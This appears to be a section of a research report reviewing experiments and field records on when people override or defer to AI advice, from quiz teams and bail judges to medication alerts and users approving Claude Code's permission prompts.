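Jones and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer, but a supervisor can often wait to decide until she knows more. AI advice seems to make people less willing to wait. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their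 AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
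| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment without money at stake, access to AI reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

When money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. By the earlier decision rule, answering was worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of being right, was above 50%. People with AI access in the second experiment reported an average confidence of about 74, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were right only 17% of the time, so their error was in estimating *p*.

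People without AI had the opposite problem. They were fairly well calibrated, reporting an average confidence of 38 and being right 33% of the time, but they declined only 21% of the questions. On those numbers, they should have declined most of them.

Money made people slightly more careful with the AI. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, using it less would have improved accuracy even if people couldn't tell which answers were bad. These experiments therefore can't show whether money improved people's judgement or just made them more reluctant to use the AI.

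Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people couldn't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was so unreliable. But the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest one, so people used to a good assistant had some reason to expect good answers. The experiments are better evidence of how much people trust an AI by default than of how they treat one they have seen fail.

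### Overriding the wrong suggestions

An experiment must include both good and bad advice to show whether people can tell them apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings each were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications, the asking price and GPT-5.1's answer before deciding. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings on which the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants received no feedback.

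Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all decisions. Overrides of right advice made up 20.8% of decisions and overrides of wrong advice 9.7%. Because the AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong, this means participants overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, slightly better than random. Their signal detection sensitivity, *d*′, was about 0.3, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 for the three hypothetical supervisors described earlier.

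Their final accuracy was 75% + 9.7% − 20.8% = 63.9%, by the formula given earlier. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

The experiment also tested how people respond when an AI's verdicts agree. GPT-5.1 produced one verdict from the photographs alone, another from the specifications alone and an overall verdict from all the information. Half the participants saw all three. The researchers balanced the listings so that the overall verdict was equally accurate whether or not the other two matched, so agreement was not evidence that it was correct.

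People treated it as evidence anyway. When the two separate verdicts matched, showing them raised the share of correct advice people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

Agreement between a model's answers is usually somewhat informative, so giving it a little weight is reasonable. But disagreement was more informative in Zhang and colleagues' finance tests, and the car buyers ignored disagreement.

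### When people give the AI too little weight

People can also trust their own judgement too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. Each statement came with GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the chance that it was true. Participants could search the web, and they learned the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance at a further $20.

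Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI, but they did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

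People gave the AI's estimates too little weight even when they spent less time on a statement, so spending less time did not mean they trusted the AI completely. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this underweighting almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and a quick search suggests that it is false. If such searches are right 62% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, the odds that the statement is true are 9 × 0.38/0.62, or about 5.5 to 1. That is an 85% chance, so the person should answer "true". If she believes that her search is 95% reliable, she puts the chance at 32% and overrides a good prediction. She can therefore put in less effort because the AI sounds sure and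 still trust the little she finds too much. (In the experiment, the drop in effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate.)

### Automating some cases and assisting on others

Agarwal and colleagues use these results to work out which statements people should judge. If *x* is the AI's estimated probability that a statement is true, the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of people who answer correctly after seeing *x*. The AI should decide when its accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*). Otherwise, a person should decide.

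The shape of *V* determines how much to tell that person. In this experiment *V* was convex (it curved upwards), so people did better, on average, with exact estimates than with a single average. The best policy is therefore to show them the exact estimate.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
| People see one of three estimates: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% |
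| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People see the AI's exact estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% |

A second experiment, with new participants, tested the five policies that involve people, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction. The best policy gains most of its advantage by not giving people the cases where the AI is confident, and showing them the AI's estimate on the remaining cases adds almost nothing.

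This policy works only if the AI's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar way of sorting cases on factual questions, difficult exam questions, long documents and tests of deception. Using whichever answer the confidence scores favoured raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

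The developer has the same problem, because her coding agent's confidence barely distinguishes working patches from failing ones. Agarwal and colleagues also treat all errors as equally harmful. If a wrong fix loses nine times as much as a right one saves, as in the earlier worked example, she should accept a fix unchecked only above 97% confidence, whereas their policy automates at 69%. The gain from combining people with AI also shrinks as the AI improves. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best mix of people and AI was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

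### Quiz teams that used AI well

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report a much better result from people who knew their subject. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI agents as teammates. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before making the final decision.

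Participants' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4%. After discussion, 81.7% of the teams' final answers were right, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. This is unusual. According to Mishra and colleagues' review of earlier work, people working with AI did worse, on average across 106 experiments, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

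The teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one (under-reliance), and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time (over-reliance). These rates may not be directly comparable, because Gor and colleagues sometimes describe the 1.7% as a share of all cases in which the team started out right, which would include cases where neither agent offered a wrong answer. Excluding those cases would raise the over-reliance rate and might remove the difference.

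These rates changed when an agent agreed with the other agent or with the team. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up their own right answers more than 10% of the time. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A developer who already suspects the adding-up function should be especially careful when an agent also points to it.

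With practice, teams got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed. Their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds, with the clearest gains on hard questions. In another part of the game, agents could answer without permission and lose points, but a team could mute them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. However, 73% of the mutings came later than the best time in hindsight, after an agent may already have lost the team points.

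### Why both patterns occur

The same people can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI, because the two mistakes happen on different suggestions. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the right advice. Which mistake is more common in an experiment depends partly on the AI. The AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' study gave hardly any right advice, so participants had almost no chance to under-rely on it.

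| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details, no money at stake (Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment) | 28% | Almost always wrong | 10% |
| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | Not tested | 75% | 64% |
| Wikipedia statements (Agarwal and colleagues) | 67% (predicted) | 73% | 74% |
| Quiz questions (Gor and colleagues) | 43% | 59% (random agent) | 82% |

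In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. Yet 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People tend to defer to the AI when they feel ignorant and resist its advice when they feel sure, but neither feeling is a good guide to whether the AI is right.

The quiz players probably did better because they could check their agents' suggestions. Someone who can't recall a name may recognise it when an agent suggests it, and can test it against the clues in the question. The players had also seen their agents succeed and fail. The car buyers had no way to confirm what a car was worth and never learned the experts' verdicts. If the developer reruns the sales report and counts the orders, her situation is closer to that of the quiz players.

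### Do aids help people tell right from wrong?

An aid can raise accuracy by improving people's judgement, or just by making them agree more often with an AI that is usually right. Mishra and colleagues' experiment can separate the two effects. Besides the extra verdicts, they varied whether participants saw written explanations.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy | *d*′ |
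|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.3 |
| Verdict and the two separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.2 |
| Verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.3 |
| All verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.4 |

Accuracy rose by five percentage points from the first row to the last, but *d*′, calculated here from the paper's rates, barely changed. The fullest display mainly made people agree more, so they overrode less of the wrong advice. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same display would have made their decisions worse.

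Explanations may help people judge advice better when people can question them. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded more people than hints did, but also seemed to help them spot bad arguments. Among participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser on an early question, 81% switched after a conversation when the adviser's answer was true, and 48% switched when it was false. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. The resulting *d*′, a measure of how well people distinguished true answers from false ones, was about 0.9 for conversations and slightly below zero for hints.

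This is the best evidence in these experiments that an aid improved discernment, but it is tentative. The analysis was exploratory, people felt sure about the questions, and the advantage did not appear on the first question. Conversations also did more harm when the adviser was wrong about the fifth question.

Quiz teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They also favoured explanations that contained quotations or reused the question's wording, although coherence and the understanding of the question shown in an explanation were better signs that the answer was right. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked among the strongest predictors of both trust and correctness. The players did not see different explanations at random, so better agents may simply have cited more clues.

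Confidence scores help only if they are informative. When quiz teams said they had relied on the scores to revise an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time. The agents came from different builders, and one agent's 90% could mean something different from another's. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people shown calibrated estimates were about six percentage points more accurate than people working without AI, and three levels of confidence worked almost as well as exact figures. But no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the gain may come from the answer itself. Mishra and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which showing people how likely the advice was to be correct helped them tell good advice from bad.

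Another approach is to slow people down. Mishra and colleagues write in their review that "cognitive forcing", which makes advice take more effort to accept, reduces over-reliance. But that could happen because people accept less advice overall, rather than because they get better at telling good advice from bad. In their own experiment, everyone had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and people still accepted most of the wrong verdicts. The experiment had no comparison group that could answer sooner, so it can't show whether the pause helped.

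Xu and colleagues tested two alternatives to giving people a single ready-made answer, using the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The first showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The improvement came mostly from people adopting right answers more often, with little sign that they had become better at catching wrong ones.

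The second method split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those on which the model was unsure. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on factual searches, though each figure is based on about 30 questions at most. Accuracy didn't improve on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions dealt with the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. Since the model wrote the final answers, higher accuracy doesn't show that people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

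The developer could still use the idea, since checking whether order 1047 is already in the table twice is easier than checking whether the whole fix is right.

### Short tasks, unfamiliar questions and low stakes

Most of these tasks took a minute or two. Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and all five took place in one session. Tests this short would not show the effects of working with the same agent for months, which gives a developer far more chances to learn its weaknesses but also more time to get used to accepting its work.

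The questions were also unusual, because researchers often chose ones that people knew little about or that the AI would get wrong. A manager therefore can't use the rates of over-reliance to estimate how often her staff accept bad advice. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the same advice with and without feedback, are more likely to carry over to real work. Even so, an adviser told to defend a false answer may argue differently from a coding agent that has made a mistake.

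Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, and a wrong answer about a film cost at most ten cents. Even that small sum made people use the AI less, so a developer who could lose the order table might be much more careful. But if she has no way to check the AI's suggestions, higher stakes may make her decline more of them without making her better at judging which are wrong.

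People did not supervise a coding agent in any of these six papers, though 1,053 people approved commands in a separate test. In most of the experiments, people had to rely on what they already knew and what the AI told them. Only Agarwal and colleagues' participants could look up the facts, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. Experiments without that option probably understate how well supervisors can do when checking is quick, but they are a better guide to work in which supervisors cannot check what the AI tells them.

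## Override records from medicine, courts and finance

Since at least 2000, hospitals have logged how doctors respond to computer warnings, and courts and public agencies have records of decisions that went against a risk score. Unlike most volunteers in experiments, the people in these records do the same task for years and make decisions with real consequences. But a log of overrides doesn't show whether the overrides improved outcomes.

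### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant despite a risk-score recommendation to release him before trial, nobody can learn whether he would have come back to court. If the judge releases a defendant who was recommended for detention, the result is visible. The record therefore shows how lenient overrides turned out, but not harsh ones.

Overrides also tend to fall on unusual cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The high-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation had fewer prior arrests and convictions than those they detained. After release, their rate of missing court or being rearrested was 14.8 percentage points higher than that of low-risk defendants. The overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, because the judges may have released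 the safest of the high-risk defendants.

No one knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on how many would have offended or missed court, from none to all of them, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Researchers have reduced this kind of uncertainty by using cases assigned by chance, a software fault, loans whose outcomes they already knew, and later review by experts.

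### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota. About 60 judges took turns on shifts, so it was largely chance which judge heard a case, and judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their results show how almost the whole low-scoring group behaves when free. No judge released quite everyone, so the researchers extended the trend across judges. To take invented figures, if judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%, releasing the whole group should give about 16%. (Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.)

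They then compared each judge with the score at the same release rate:

effect of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − misconduct rate from releasing the same share of defendants, lowest scores first

A judge who releases 83% of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 83% with the lowest scores, so leniency alone doesn't make the judge look bad.

In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

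The better judges overrode the score about as often as the rest, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so their override rates would not have identified them. The two groups had similar years of experience, but far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the score ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

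The evidence about the judges' reasons is only suggestive. The main result is firmer, though it assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in that city allows them no other aim, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes.

A court would still struggle to identify the judges who should be free to override. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can move a judge's rate by three percentage points either way, which is more than the average effect of overriding. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the score, but could not reliably identify which ones. A manager with a few dozen overrides per employee has much less data for making the same judgment.

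Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where some judges' cases came with an algorithm's recommendation and others did not. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that decisions changed even where the predictions of risk had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. A supervisor who must justify overriding an AI's suggestions, but never accepting them, has a similar reason to follow them.

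### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

A software fault let researchers study how trained staff respond to wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and the researchers later recalculated them.

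Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked because of a wrong score. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

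The staff may never have noticed the fault. They could have avoided following the wrong scores just by judging each case from the phone call and the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test how much either factor mattered, and people who start the job with a score on the screen may never develop the same skill.

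Staff still followed more than half of the false "mandatory" labels, and below the top scores there was much less evidence that they caught scores that were too high. The recalculated score is also only a better prediction, and nobody visited the families whom staff screened out. But staff did gain something from the tool. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after it was introduced, while the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%. Other changes over those years could explain some of that rise.

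### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) used old personal loans that borrowers had already repaid or defaulted on, so every outcome was known. At a large German savings bank, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They first gave their own advice on whether to invest, then saw an AI model's risk rating and gave their final advice. They earned ten euros for each right answer on two loans picked at random.

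The final advice differed from the model's in 30% of cases, and its accuracy was three percentage points lower, a gap that could be chance (*p* = 0.23). By the earlier formula for final accuracy, about 13.5% of all cases were correct overrides and 16.5% were wrong ones. The bankers were therefore right in about 45% of their overrides. (They saw the model's rating but not its recommendation, so some may not have known that they were departing from it.)

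Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With only 27 bankers, though, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about eight percentage points to a gain of two. A large gain would have been surprising, because the bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the model.

The researchers then gave the advice to customers at two branches and included 130 of them in the analysis. Customers who heard that a banker had worked with an AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those who heard it came from an AI alone, although both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the joint advice about as often when the researchers presented it as the banker's own, so the combination of person and machine doesn't seem to have been what persuaded them. A follow-up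 online experiment suggested that emotional trust in a human adviser played a part.

These customers earned more because they followed the advice more, but they would have lost more if the advice had been bad. A supervisor's approval can make others trust a suggestion even when her review hasn't improved it.

### Medication alerts

When doctors prescribe electronically, software may warn them about an allergy, an interaction between two drugs or a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys. They override the alert by prescribing anyway. Researchers usually judge these decisions by asking pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's records afterwards. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, whose results varied enormously:

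| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. Nobody observed what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert, so the reviewers' verdicts are used instead.

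Later reviews confirm that high override rates are normal. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and put the override rate for these alerts at 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, put it at 79.8%.

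Many alerts deserve an override, so these rates don't necessarily show carelessness. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 93%. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so a typical set of alerts probably has a larger share of relevant ones.

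Some overrides seem to hurt patients. Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm from drugs, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode most often. Reviewers judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

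*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Such trials compare care with and without alerts, so they measure the combined effect of the alerts and doctors' freedom to override them. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed, but the odds of a harmful interaction fell by only 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. A real benefit is therefore possible but not demonstrated, and these results don't establish that doctors should accept more alerts.

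*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies and more kinds of alert, and its findings are more favourable. Almost all of the studies reported better prescribing. It also describes a hospital system that gave doctors almost no way to override an alert against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Four patients who needed treatment immediately had to wait for it.

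Override rates can also rise with the number of alerts. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received 20 or fewer kidney alerts over three years overrode an average of 70%, while the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Fatigue could explain the difference, because kidney alerts were only 2% of all the alerts in that system. The 40 may also have had more patients whose weak kidneys they already knew about. Still, reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of the overrides appropriate.

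Prescribers override alerts less often when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before and 4% when they had not. The prescribers were clearly reading the alerts. Earlier use is relevant to the decision, although it doesn't prove that the drug is safe for that patient.

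### Wrong AI results in imaging

Researchers can establish the right answer for a medical scan first and then plant errors in the AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The AI's first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

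Those figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how readers would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI. The AI gave false findings on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable when working without AI and 23% when working with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

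Breast screening often uses two readers, and the second can overturn the first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI rather than a person. But the second readers' willingness to overrule the AI did not make up for its additional false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%.

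*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how radiology residents assessed breast cases when given cancer risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, half of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases with a correct estimate and in 67.3% of cases with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most among residents early in their training and stayed stable among advanced residents.

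In all three experiments that compared readers by experience, the more experienced readers were less often misled by wrong AI suggestions. Experience made no visible difference among the bail judges. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can check the AI's suggestion against the scan, while a judge deciding bail has no way to see whether the defendant will return to court.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

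People override well when they know something relevant that the system doesn't. The child-welfare staff had heard the call and could open the correct records. The bankers had no extra facts, and their overrides were right about half the time. But extra facts aren't enough. Most of the bail judges had them and still did worse than the score. Before overriding, a supervisor should be able to name the fact she is relying on and give some reason to think it predicts the outcome. The developer at the online shop passes this test if she has seen order 1047 twice in last night's report. If she is only uneasy because another agent caused an outage last week, she is making the weaker judges' mistake.

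Feedback on past decisions should help professionals learn which facts matter, but these professions provide little of it. A judge who detains too many low-risk defendants never sees whether they would have returned to court if released. Doctors have a similar problem, and researchers often lack outcome data too. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Feedback helped people spot a bad adviser in the laboratory, but none of these field studies tested it by giving it to some professionals and not others, so we can only infer that it would improve experts' overrides.

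According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, frequent false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. Developers who answer permission prompts all day may form the opposite habit of approving everything. Fewer, better alerts help with both problems, while telling people to concentrate harder probably doesn't.

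### Systems that argue in prose

A risk score is a single number that measures the same thing in every case, and an alert appears when a fixed rule applies. Staff can learn how these tools behave and compare their output with what they know. A coding agent or writing assistant produces something different each time, so its user may not see two similar suggestions in a month. It also gives reasons for its suggestions and replies to objections.

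An AI's stated reasons could make overrides better or worse. The child-welfare score came with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong output, and notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The residents' experiment comes closest, but its errors were scripted estimates from an old model that nobody could question.

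A developer may have a smaller information advantage than the hotline staff had. A coding agent can usually read the same files as the developer, and more of them. The facts it lacks are often outside the code, for example that a payment provider sends some orders twice or that an owner counts an exchange as one sale. Those facts are the most likely to justify overriding the agent, and the developer can also give them to it.

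## Usage records from coding agents

Software logs the decision every time the developer at the online shop refuses a command, stops the agent midway or closes its change without using it. Companies that make coding agents can count millions of these decisions, and researchers can study the ones that programmers make in public on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. Unlike most volunteers in experiments, these programmers are working on their own projects. But like the bail records, the logs show what people decided and seldom whether they were right.

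### Approving commands and plans

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic takes this approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them. They may, but the rate alone doesn't show it, since perhaps only three commands in 100 deserved refusal.

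The 97% figure also leaves out the least cautious users, because people who turn off permission prompts aren't asked to approve actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. So more than 97% of the agent's actions must have gone ahead without a refusal.

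Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. One reason may be that plans come up far less often. A plan can also be wrong about what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does, and it is easy to change. People who ask for a plan probably also intend to read it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejections asked for only a small change, or whether the revised plans led to better code. The 39% therefore shows that users are willing to object to plans, but not whether they object to the right ones.

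### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

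Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, although other explanations also fit the numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval comes from people finding the setting they wanted. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions also likes the tool enough to have kept using it.

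More interruptions don't necessarily mean more objections overall. If a turn involves three permission prompts, each with a 3% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 9%. A user who switches to automatic approval would no longer make those refusals, and an increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace only about half of them.

Many interruptions aren't overrides. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude assigned these reasons, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them against the sessions because of privacy rules.

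Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because a good supervisor will step in less if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude judged success here too, and the employees' tasks and habits may have changed over those months.

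People supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among tool calls by agents that Anthropic's business customers ran, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly makes up for the lighter supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A question gives the developer a chance to mention that the payment provider sends some orders twice, but she can't rely on being asked, because the data don't show that the agent asks at the right times.

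### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if approved.

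The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Readers can work out where the two overlapped from the published totals.

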